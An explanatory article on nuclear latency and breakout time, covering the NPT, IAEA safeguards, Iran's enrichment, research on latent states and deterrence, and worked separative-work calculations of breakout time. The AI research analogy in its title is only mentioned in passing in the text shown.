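# Nuclear latency and breakout time, and whether a similar measure could work for automated AI research

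## What do nuclear latency and breakout time mean?

A state has nuclear latency if it could make nuclear weapons but has not. The usual sign is a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium. Those materials are the hardest part of a bomb to get, and the same plants serve the civil nuclear industry. Breakout time is how long the state would need to produce enough material for one weapon, using the plants and stocks that outsiders know about. Diplomats built the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around this measure. More recently, people who work on AI policy have borrowed the term for the ability of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems.

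Both terms describe what a state can do, regardless of what it intends. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, distinguished "industrial capacity" from "future intention" in October 2006, according to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), a Washington think tank. He said Iran had the capacity to enrich uranium, but that "the jury is still out" on whether it had a weapons programme.

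### Why the same plants make fuel and bombs

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the element with its own atomic weight) that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to the 3 to 5% that most power reactors need, or the roughly 90% that weapons designers want. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, a cylinder spinning at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Plants therefore link many centrifuges into cascades, where each machine passes its enriched gas to the next.

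An operator who has made 5% uranium for a power station can put it back in as feed and carry on. The cascades may need some rearranging for the higher grades, but the machines are the same. Carlson (2021), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region*, puts the time for that rearrangement at weeks or even days. (John Carlson ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office from 1989 to 2010.)

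Most of the enrichment work also comes early. Natural uranium has roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% uranium-235 there are 19, and at 60% there is fewer than one, so the machines have far less gas to process as the grade rises. Carlson put the share of total effort needed to reach 5% at around 70% in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* (2015), and at "almost ninety percent" in 2021. By either figure, a state with a large stockpile of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the work. The lower figure is closer to what the standard enrichment formula gives on ordinary assumptions.

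Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). On Carlson's 2021 figures, fuelling a typical reactor takes about 110,000 SWU a year. Material for one weapon takes about 5,000, or under 1,000 if the plant starts from reactor-grade uranium. A plant sized for a single reactor could therefore make material for about twenty bombs a year from natural uranium, although it would be too small to be economic. Carlson reports an industry view that enrichment becomes economic at around 3 million SWU a year, enough for 20 reactors.

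Plutonium forms in a running reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel along with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates it chemically, and some countries have done this to make new reactor fuel. Plutonium from normal power-reactor operation typically contains about 55% plutonium-239, compared with 93% or more in weapons-grade material, but Carlson notes that specialists treat almost all plutonium as already usable in a weapon in principle. A plant the size Japan chose for its Rokkasho site can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a thousand times the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

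### What the treaty allows and what inspectors do

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 distinguishes the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from its other parties. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. Under Article IV, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

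The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explicitly mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued over that gap for decades. Iran reads Article IV as covering every stage of the fuel cycle. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, rejects this reading and calls the idea of a universal right to enrich "pernicious" in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024). Carlson (2015) notes that the treaty does not define peaceful purposes, and argues that a state that enriches in order to keep a bomb within reach is hardly pursuing one. He would read "manufacture" in Article II to include preparing to manufacture, because otherwise a state would stay within the rules until it had fully assembled a weapon.

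As support, he cites a Soviet draft of September 1965 that would have banned states from preparing for manufacture. The draft seems to weaken his case at least as much as it helps, because the negotiators saw this wording and the final text omits it. But he and Ford object to particular programmes, and neither claims that an inspected plant with a real civil customer breaks the treaty.

Inspection, which the IAEA calls safeguards, consists largely of checking records with the help of instruments. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, states declare what nuclear material they have, where it is and what it is for, and the agency checks these declarations independently. Inspectors compare an operator's records with the state's reports, measure the material, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras. Under the basic agreement, according to the IAEA, routine inspections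 cover only the points in a facility through which nuclear material should flow. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors access to many more sites, usually on 24 hours' notice, so they can look for anything the state has not declared. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, though in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states they cover only selected facilities.

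Inspectors can notice and report a government's misuse of a plant, but they cannot stop it, and they do not rule on motives. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA describes a method for working out the technically plausible routes by which a state might get bomb material, and specifies that the method "does not involve judgements about a State's intention". ElBaradei explained this restraint in a Vienna speech, the IAEA's *Addressing Verification Challenges* (2006), saying that the agency has no means of reading future intentions and that intentions change.

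### The vocabulary, and Iran as an example

Analysts usually measure breakout time up to the point at which a state has one "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA defines this as the approximate amount for which it cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or above). This is not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often take it for that, and Moore (2025) explains why in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, making different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium sites about twice as often, and he regards the agency as already chronically underfunded.

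In a breakout in the strict sense, a state races to produce fissile material for a bomb at plants that outsiders know about. It expects them to notice and bets that it can finish before they intervene. In a sneak-out, it produces the material at an undeclared site and hopes that nobody notices. Carlson thinks a state able to build its own centrifuges is more likely to choose an undeclared site, since changes at a declared plant would reveal what it was doing. Weaponisation covers everything after the material is produced: the device's design, the shaped explosives that compress the core, the neutron source that starts the reaction, and a warhead that survives re-entry. Breakout time, as analysts normally define it, doesn't include weaponisation.

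Latency and hedging are harder to tell apart from outside. A state can become latent unintentionally by developing a nuclear fuel industry, whereas a hedging state deliberately keeps a quick path to the bomb without deciding to build one. Carlson estimates that a hedging state could build a bomb within several weeks to a few years, and that a merely latent state would take longer. He says a hedging state also does some weaponisation work and acquires missiles. Much of this is hard to detect, and he concedes that the only visible indicator may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no convincing civil reason. "Threshold state" is a looser label for a latent country that would need only a political decision and a fairly short effort to build a bomb.

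Iran shows how the terms differ. It is latent because it can build and run centrifuges. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, against a limit of 3.67% in the 2015 deal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). That stock contains some 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and needs only a little more enrichment to reach 90%, which is why Iran is called a threshold state. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb, so the claim that it is hedging is an inference, supported by the fact that its power reactor does not run on 60% uranium.

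Breakout would mean enriching the stock to 90% at a plant the inspectors know about, and sneak-out would mean doing so at one they don't. The distinction has been less clear since the strikes. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025, but had not let the agency inspect it as of 13 November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also cannot locate the 60% uranium. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", in a report quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any material. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, according to Murphy's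 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). If Iran did make 90% uranium by either route, it would still have to turn it into a weapon.

### Why time is the unit

In the Vienna speech, a week after North Korea's first nuclear test, ElBaradei called states with these plants "virtual nuclear weapon States". He suspected that some countries were taking up enrichment as a hedge, and he feared that another 20 or 30 states would be able to produce weapons in a very short time, in addition to the nine that already had them. At Carnegie he used the word "overnight". Carlson finds such claims simplistic. He notes that people who describe Japan as a screwdriver's turn from the bomb forget the weaponisation work and delivery systems it would need, and its long-held commitment against nuclear weapons.

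The worry behind the phrase holds even if "overnight" is an exaggeration. Under the usual reading of the treaty, a state can build centrifuges, declare them, and admit inspectors while each machine it adds shortens its path to a bomb. By the time it clearly violates the treaty, it may be nearly done. Outsiders therefore track how much time the state would still need, because a warning is useful only if it leaves them long enough to act.

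The IAEA had built time into its routine long before breakout became a public word. Its older inspection criteria rest on conversion times, estimates of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | 1–3 weeks |
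| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 3–12 months |

These estimates cover the time needed to turn nuclear material into metal weapon parts. They are deliberately pessimistic, because the agency assumes the state has already built and tested everything else. Breakout time mostly concerns the earlier step of making the material, which depends heavily on the size of the enrichment plant. In 2015 Carlson compared the 12 months Iran would need under the new deal with the time it would need if it later built the million-SWU plant its officials had talked about. With that plant, Iran could make enough material for one weapon in as little as two days. Even if inspectors caught the diversion at once, it would hardly help, because governments would still be deliberating when Iran finished. Iran might also build such a plant purely to make fuel.

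Ford describes latency as a continuum and thinks almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to. He concludes that "some form of latency will always be with us", because the knowledge cannot be erased and rebuilding would be far easier than the first attempt was. On this view, asking whether a state is latent is less useful than asking how close it is to a bomb, a quality he admits is vague, and which state it is. Many people worry about Iran, for example, but few worry about Germany's share in Urenco, the European enrichment company.

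Breakout time measures part of that closeness but not the "who", and Ford and Carlson disagree about which of the two deserves the effort. Ford would keep export controls and inspections, but he thinks preventing proliferation has become mainly a political problem of influencing what governments decide, by deterrence if need be. He traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy. The report predicted that a nation would hesitate to seize the plants on its soil if other nations had similar plants on theirs. Carlson wants fewer national plants and international control of those that remain.

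The disagreement is largely about whether the capacity to build nuclear weapons can lead a government to want them. Carlson thinks it can, because a government that builds a plant in good faith still gains the option of making weapons, and may come to see that once unthinkable step as necessary when circumstances change. If he is right, enrichment in friendly countries is a risk too. Ford is more willing to judge case by case, and suggests that Japan's latency may help to deter China. A breakout estimate could not settle the disagreement, because it would be the same for Japan as for a hostile state with identical plants and stocks.

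## Which states are latent, and are they more dangerous for it?

To find out whether enrichment and reprocessing plants make a state more dangerous, researchers have compared how latent and non-latent states behave. The comparison requires a list of latent states, and for years the commonly cited counts were unreliable.

The best-known estimate of the number of latent states comes from ElBaradei, who told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2004 that, by some estimates, 40 countries or more had the know-how to make nuclear weapons. If they also had the fissile material, he said, the world was relying mainly on their good intentions. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) describes how others misreported the remark. In 2005 Greenpeace announced that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months, and said ElBaradei had admitted it. In 2007 the Austrian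 government changed "know-how" to "technical capability". Both dropped the condition about fissile material. Several authors also quoted his 2006 warning about another 20 or 30 states as if it were a count of existing latent states.

Political scientists had done little better. Stephen Meyer's 1984 book scored countries on ten indicators, such as steel production, electricity supply and uranium deposits, and found 34 with a latent capability in 1982. Because Meyer had no direct measure of bomb-making skill, he assumed that a country had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and that it had explosives and electronics specialists if it manufactured cars. Richard Stoll later extended the count to 1992 and, assuming that any country could buy uranium, found 48.

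None of these indicators measures whether a country can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and the omission produced some strange rankings. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the indicators in 2007. In their data for 2001, Trinidad and Tobago ranks closer to a bomb than North Korea, which tested one five years later. South Africa, which had built six weapons in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kg of highly enriched uranium, falls short of full capability because it lacked chemical engineers and nitric acid.

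Sagan blames a confusion between self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually build a bomb without outside help, and latency, which is how quickly it could build one from its current position. He adds that no state has ever been self-sufficient in this sense, since even the American and Soviet programmes drew on foreign scientists or spies. The confusion mattered for policy because scholars had used the high counts to argue that export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were failing. Sagan's correction removes the main premise of that argument, though it doesn't show that the controls work.

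### Counting the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, followed Sagan's advice and counted enrichment and reprocessing plants directly. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to build anything more advanced. They included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. A later release of the data, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), lists 253.

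For each plant they recorded the dates of construction and operation, the process, and whether the scale was laboratory, pilot or commercial. They also recorded whether the plant served a military purpose, whether the state began it in secret, whether a foreign government helped, whether several countries owned it, and whether it was under international inspection.

Only ten of the 31 countries built weapons. The number of countries with a working plant has changed little since the early 1970s, peaking at 22 in 1987, so latency has not spread the way the loose counts suggested. It is less reassuring that 22 of the 31 built at least one plant for military purposes and 21 built at least one in secret.

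The dataset's weak point is its rule for calling a state latent. Fuhrmann and Tkach count any state with one working plant, so Yugoslavia, which separated small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, has the same code as Japan. They acknowledge this and record the size of each plant so that other researchers can apply a stricter rule. A count that includes every country with a civil nuclear programme can reach 69, while one that requires large-scale fuel production leaves five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

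*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) sorts a slightly different list of 32 latent states by their history with weapons. Ten had built them at some point, 17 had run a weapons programme without finishing it, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had never had one. This suggests a closer link between latency and interest in weapons than the ratio of 31 to ten does. But Japan and Germany are not among the five, so they must be among the 17, and "weapons programme" must include efforts that ended long ago. Most latent states were interested in a bomb at some time, but that is weak evidence about what they want today.

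In a statistical analysis by the same authors, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity predict whether a state acquires latency, while energy consumption and worries about access to energy markets generally do not. Governments usually justify enrichment plants by their need for fuel, and these results are a reason for some scepticism about that. These predictors also complicate every attempt to measure the effects of latency.

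### Estimating the time instead

A yes-or-no code leaves out what governments most want to know, how long a state would take to build a bomb. Analysts have estimated this since at least 1977, when Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues published *Swords from Plowshares*. According to Sagan's summary, they estimated one year for nine countries that already had access to fissile material, including Japan and West Germany. They estimated four years for 15 countries that had a reactor but no separated material, including Iran, and at least six years for everyone else. These estimates count from when a government decides to build a bomb, so the fact that Iran still had none nearly fifty years later does not refute them.

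Later estimates were longer. Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks in a weapons programme in 2006 and concluded that a state starting with uranium ore concentrate would need about five years to make six weapons in a crash programme, or six and a half years at a normal pace. Even a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need about four years to make its first weapon. A 2005 report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that past centrifuge programmes took an average of 14 years to reach significant production.

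Sagan objects to the assumptions behind all three. Harney's team assumed American testing and safety practices, which a state in a hurry could skip, and no secret preparation. The laboratory's average combined rich countries with poor ones, and programmes from before and after modern export controls. He concludes that any general measure of latency is probably a "chimera", because two governments that start with the same technology may differ in urgency, competence and political unity.

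How long a state would need to build a bomb can depend on the kind of bomb it wants. Outsiders often say Japan could have one in six months to a year. According to Sagan, a Japanese government study reportedly put the time at three to five years, because it assumed Japan would want a warhead small enough to fit on a missile, and would first build a breeder reactor and enlarge its reprocessing plant. Both estimates could be right, since they describe different weapons.

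*Nuclear Weapons Latency* defines latency as the expected time a state would need to develop a nuclear weapon that it could deliver by conventional means, and describes a computer model, developed at Texas A&M University, for estimating it. The user draws the possible routes to a weapon as a network of activities, such as building a plant, producing material and designing a device, and gives each activity a range of durations. The model, a type of simulation called a stochastic Petri net, is then run many times. In each run, durations vary at random, and an activity can begin only once the activities it depends on are complete. The result is a spread of completion times rather than one figure.

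The model assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, and that the analyst knows the network of routes and can estimate how long each activity takes. The developers checked it against the Manhattan Project and then against the Pakistani and South African programs. They found that A. Q. Khan, the engineer who brought centrifuge technology home to Pakistan from Europe, changed the country's route but may have saved little time. These checks are useful, but they are easier than prediction because historians already know which route each country took. When the developers let the model choose a state's most likely route, they had to add many more assumptions.

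They asked what would happen if South Korea acquired a commercial enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant using PUREX (the standard chemical method) or a pyroprocessing plant, which separates used fuel in molten salt. Any one of these would shorten the path to a weapon, and enrichment would shorten it most. In a yes-or-no dataset, South Korea's status could change only once, whichever plant it built, so the data would miss differences that would matter to a government negotiating over fuel technology.

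### How a state might use latency

A latent state might use its position to deter attack or to extract concessions. Deterrence means persuading another state not to do something. Political scientists call pushing another state to act "compellence", and many think it is harder than deterrence.

Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) sets out a theory of deterrence without weapons. The idea goes back at least to 1977, when a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would make nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether Yugoslavia had to start making them depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann opens the chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* with this episode.

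Fuhrmann describes three ways in which such a threat can work, with examples in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025). A state can threaten to acquire the bomb, as Spain did implicitly in 1973 when it showed Henry Kissinger a study of how quickly it could build one. This works only on a government that would mind the state having a bomb. A state can also threaten to build a bomb after an attack and then use it in retaliation. Finally, it can get so close to having a bomb that nobody is sure whether it already has one. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was about an even chance that North Korea had one or two weapons, which may have made some American officials more cautious during the 1994 crisis.

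For any of these threats to work, the state must also convincingly promise not to build the bomb if its rival holds back. A government that expects a rival to build the bomb regardless has no reason to hold back and some reason to strike early. Fuhrmann therefore argues that latency benefits a state when it combines enrichment or reprocessing with a "restrained" programme. He calls a programme unrestrained if the leadership has decided to build a bomb, gives it high priority with broad domestic support, and has no intention of turning back. A state that is only considering a bomb can still count as restrained.

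Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage* and later in his book *Leveraging Latency*, finds a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much for states that try to extract concessions from Washington by threatening to go nuclear. A state with too little can't make a credible threat, while one with too much struggles to convince anyone that it will stop if it gets what it wants, so conceding would gain Washington nothing. West Germany is a standard example of success. Whitlark and Mehta say it used its latent capacity to bargain hard with the United States during the Cold War in return for forgoing weapons.

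Fuhrmann and Volpe agree that reassurance matters but disagree about whether advanced technology undermines it. Fuhrmann thinks that being closer to a bomb improves deterrence if the state's conduct reassures others, while Volpe thinks that closeness makes reassurance harder. Japan supports Fuhrmann's view, since it has large plants and few governments think it is about to build a bomb. Iran fits Volpe's, because each step towards 90% enrichment made its denials harder to believe. They are also partly answering different questions. An adversary deciding whether to attack may worry most about how soon the state could build a bomb, while a patron deciding whether to make concessions also needs to know that they will settle the matter.

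### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their dataset to test whether latency deters. Each row of their data pairs a possible attacker with a possible target in one year between 1945 and 2000, for example Iraq and Kuwait in 1990. The outcome is whether the possible attacker started a militarised dispute, which includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They added latency to an existing statistical model of such disputes, which already accounted for other influences on conflict.

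With the other variables at their average values, a country with latency was nearly 40% less likely to become the target of a dispute, and this held when they accounted for active weapons programmes. Disputes between any given pair of countries are rare in any given year, so this is a large proportional fall in a small probability. Latent states were also 77% more likely to start disputes, but this result lost statistical significance once they accounted for the attacker's own pursuit of weapons. They call their findings "far from definitive" and say the correlation may or may not be causal.

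Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using a different research design, with violent disputes as the outcome, they found no sign that latency protects a state from attack or increases its success at coercing others. Latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and more likely to start disputes themselves. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and inferred that the 2015 deal, which left Iran with enrichment, would not strengthen its deterrent. The bombing of June 2025 is consistent with that inference, but it is one case, and Iran had by then gone far beyond the deal's limits.

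The disagreement is partly about what counts as a dispute. Latency might discourage threats and shows of force but make no difference once a government is willing to fight. Still, governments should not rely on a deterrent effect that appears in one reasonable research design and disappears in another.

Latency may also affect cooperation. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) used event data, which are coded records of what governments do to and with each other. They found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states that openly operated laboratory-scale plants, and fewer to states that tried to hide laboratory or pilot plants. They interpret this as Washington trying to gain influence over open programmes before they go further. But existing relations could produce much the same correlation, because the United States already gets on well with many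 states that have nothing to hide, and hostility could lead both to a state hiding its plants and to the United States making fewer overtures.

Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024) is the most ambitious attempt to get beyond correlation. It studies how fatal disputes, crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments change when a state first becomes latent, using a design-based approach, which tries to imitate an experiment by choosing comparisons carefully. Fuhrmann reports that states with sensitive plants and restrained programmes face fewer crises, move closer to their rivals in foreign policy, host more American troops if they are allies, and face a lower risk that their adversaries will build nuclear weapons. He reports that states with the same plants but unrestrained programmes get less reliable deterrence and run a higher risk of preventive attack and arms races.

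This would explain why earlier studies conflicted, since they mixed the two kinds of programme together. But restraint is much harder to observe than a plant. Historians can read a government's old papers and decide whether its leaders had committed themselves to a bomb, but foreign officials at the time had to guess. Restraint may also not be the reason for fewer crises, because a state with few enemies has less reason to want a bomb and will have fewer crises anyway.

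All these studies face the same difficulty, because states do not get enrichment plants at random. If states with dangerous rivals seek latency, as Whitlark and Mehta's analysis suggests, they will suffer more disputes for reasons unrelated to their plants, and a real deterrent effect will look smaller than it is. If states with powerful allies and strong economies seek it, they will suffer fewer disputes, and latency will seem to protect them when their allies are protecting them. Researchers can control for rivalry, alliances and wealth only as well as they can measure them. They also cannot observe an attack that a government considered and rejected, and they have only a few dozen latent states to study, some with plants that no one has yet discovered.

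### Does alarm follow capacity or perceived intent?

The statistics cannot settle the question, but comparing five countries helps. The table draws on Fuhrmann, on Fuhrmann and Tkach, and on Whitlark and Mehta.

| Country | Plants | How outsiders read its aims | Foreign reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Large-scale enrichment and reprocessing | Civil, with a bomb possible after a political decision | American aid and cooperation; some use of its latency to press China |
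| Germany | Large-scale enrichment, through Urenco | Civil today; used as a bargaining tool in the Cold War | Little alarm now |
| Brazil | Commercial-scale enrichment | Civil, with a joint inspection agency shared with Argentina | Little alarm |
| South Korea | Laboratory-scale work only | Restrained, though leaders have talked publicly of a nuclear option | Attention to the talk, and to any request for fuel technology |
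| Iran | Large-scale enrichment | Some American and Israeli officials think it wants a bomb | Sanctions, sabotage and bombing |

Capacity alone cannot explain the last column. Japan, Germany, Brazil and Iran all have substantial plants, but only Iran's have been hit by air strikes. Still, a state does seem to need some capacity to use latency. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in March 2025 that it was time to "reach for opportunities related to nuclear weapons", but Fuhrmann considers Poland's chances of using latency bleak because it has no enrichment or reprocessing and is too far from a bomb to credibly threaten to build one.

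Alliances are an obvious alternative explanation. The United States protects Japan, Germany and South Korea but regards Iran as an adversary, and governments tend to give their friends the benefit of the doubt. Comparing one country at different times avoids some of this problem. West Germany was also an American ally during the Cold War, yet Washington worried enough about its nuclear options to bargain over them. The main changes since then have been in Germany's situation and what others expect of it.

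Whether a latent state causes alarm also depends on which country is judging it. Joe Biden, as vice president, told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea. Satoshi Morimoto, a former Japanese defence minister, has said that the country's latency has great deterrent value. Japan's plants reassure Washington and are meant to worry Beijing, so the lack of alarm about Japan is largely limited to its friends.

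Perceived intent and capacity are also less separate than the comparison implies, because officials infer intentions partly from plants and stocks. A reactor fleet explains a stock of uranium enriched to 5%, but not Iran's stock enriched to 60%. Officials also treat secrecy as evidence of intent, and Iran had hidden both plants and weapons work. They therefore seem to be alarmed by capacity that a civil programme does not explain, especially when an adversary holds it. Japan does not fit this pattern neatly, since its Rokkasho plant could separate far more plutonium than a weapons programme would need, and it is disputed whether its reactors need plutonium fuel.

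### New interest in national enrichment

More governments may soon test these judgements. Alvin Chew's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, reports that more countries are asking for access to enrichment as small modular reactors (compact reactors with standard parts) come into use. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, so some governments want their own plants as insurance against a supply shock. Saudi Arabia had voiced interest earlier, after the 2015 deal let Iran keep its centrifuges, and Fuhrmann expected in 2025 that some of NATO's eastern members might expand their civil nuclear capabilities.

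Chew argues that latency is not proliferation, and that reducing a country's desire for weapons matters more than curbing its latency. He points out that Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium under inspection. He rejects a proposal to confine enrichment to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states because it would deepen the treaty's inequality and the world's dependence on Russia. Two-thirds of the countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset never built a bomb, which supports his claim that latency is not proliferation.

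Chew's own evidence also gives reason for worry. Many small reactors will need fuel enriched to between 5 and 20%, and he accepts that stockpiles of it would significantly shorten breakout times. A state with such a stockpile could have peaceful aims today and still leave its neighbours with less warning if a later government chose to build a weapon.

He wants the IAEA to consider a country's intent as well as technical data, drawing on intelligence and on knowledge of the country's politics. This would be a large change for an agency that avoids judging intentions. Inspectors would also have to label some members as suspect for reasons other than what they find at the plants, and those governments would then have an incentive to limit inspections.

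Waiting until intentions become clear can also mean acting too late. In preliminary work that Whitlark and Mehta describe, sanctions, military force and diplomatic pressure had no clear effect on whether states gave up latency once they had it. If that result holds, outsiders have the best chance of influencing a national enrichment programme before the plant exists, when they know least about what its owner will eventually want.

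## How is breakout time calculated?

To calculate breakout time, an analyst estimates how much enrichment a state still has to do to get enough enriched uranium for one bomb, then divides that by how much its centrifuges can do in a year, whatever the state intends. Both figures are in separative work units (SWU). Experts who disagree about the result nearly always disagree about the numbers that go into it.

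### The formula

A plant takes in one stream of uranium, called the feed, and sends out two. The product has a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste, which engineers call tails, has a lower one. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and waste, and let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium vanishes inside the plant, so the masses must balance, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235 alone:

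F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

An analyst who chooses the three shares and the amount of product can solve these two equations for the feed and the waste. The separative work is then:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value function, V, depends only on the share of uranium-235. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238, so bomb material and waste with very little uranium-235 both have high values. Separative work is the total value of the two output streams minus the value of the feed.

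Since V has no units, separative work is strictly measured in kilograms, but it is easier to think of it as effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares an enrichment plant to a pump of fixed power, which can push a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further. The plant can enrich a large amount of uranium slightly, for a reactor, or a small amount a great deal, for a bomb.

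*SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) traces the formula to wartime Britain. Paul Dirac introduced the unit in an unpublished paper of 1941, and Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls developed it in 1942. If a mixture with concentration c of the wanted isotope is split into two equal parts, one richer by a small amount d and the other poorer by d, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) changes in proportion to d²/(c(1 − c)). Fuchs and Peierls then divided by c(1 − c) a second time. They argued that c(1 − c) is the fraction of pairs of molecules that are unlike, and that effort spent on like pairs achieves nothing. V is the function whose second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, is 1/(c(1 − c))².

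Bernstein, a physicist, was not convinced, because a centrifuge acts on single molecules, not pairs. He wrote of the second division, "I cannot explain what I do not understand." He found more sense in a 1978 article by the chemical engineer John Opfell, which connected the same function to free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. He also warned that the function gives a theoretical minimum, and that a real machine uses far more energy.

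None of this affects breakout estimates much. Analysts generally infer a centrifuge's output from what a plant has produced, then use the same formula to calculate what a bomb requires, so the unit only has to be consistent. Some older versions of V have extra terms (a constant and a multiple of x), but these cancel because of the two balance equations.

### One bomb's worth from natural uranium

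The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Suppose a state starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and produces waste that is 0.3% uranium-235. The balance equations give the feed as P × (p − w)/(f − w), which is 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 6,067 kg. Subtracting the product leaves about 6,039 kg of waste, which contains about 18 of the 43 kg of uranium-235 in the feed.

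Multiplying each mass by its value, with unrounded figures, gives:

| Stream | Mass (kg) | V | Mass × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 90% | 27.8 | 1.758 | 49 |
| Waste, 0.3% | 6,039 | 5.771 | 34,856 |
| Feed, 0.711% | 6,067 | 4.869 | 29,541 |

The work is 49 + 34,856 − 29,541, or about 5,364 SWU. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, rounds this kind of figure to about 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (March 2015).

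At that time Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges. At 0.9 SWU a year each, they would produce 8,100 SWU a year, so 5,364 SWU would take 0.66 of a year, or just under eight months. Heinonen, using his rounder figure and 1 SWU a year per machine, got six to seven months.

### Why the stock matters more than the machines

Iran did not have to start from natural uranium, because it already had tonnes of uranium at about 3.5%. Repeating the calculation for richer starting material, with the same product, waste and machines, shows how much difference that makes:

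| Starting material | Feed needed | SWU still needed | Share of work already done | Time at 8,100 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,070 kg | 5,360 | none | 8 months |
| 3.5% | 780 kg | 1,980 | 63% | 3 months |
| 20% | 127 kg | 510 | 90% | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 | 98% | 6 days |

Doubling the number of centrifuges would cut a breakout time of eight months to four. A state starting with natural uranium would need more than 380,000 IR-1 centrifuges to break out in six days, which is possible with a stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

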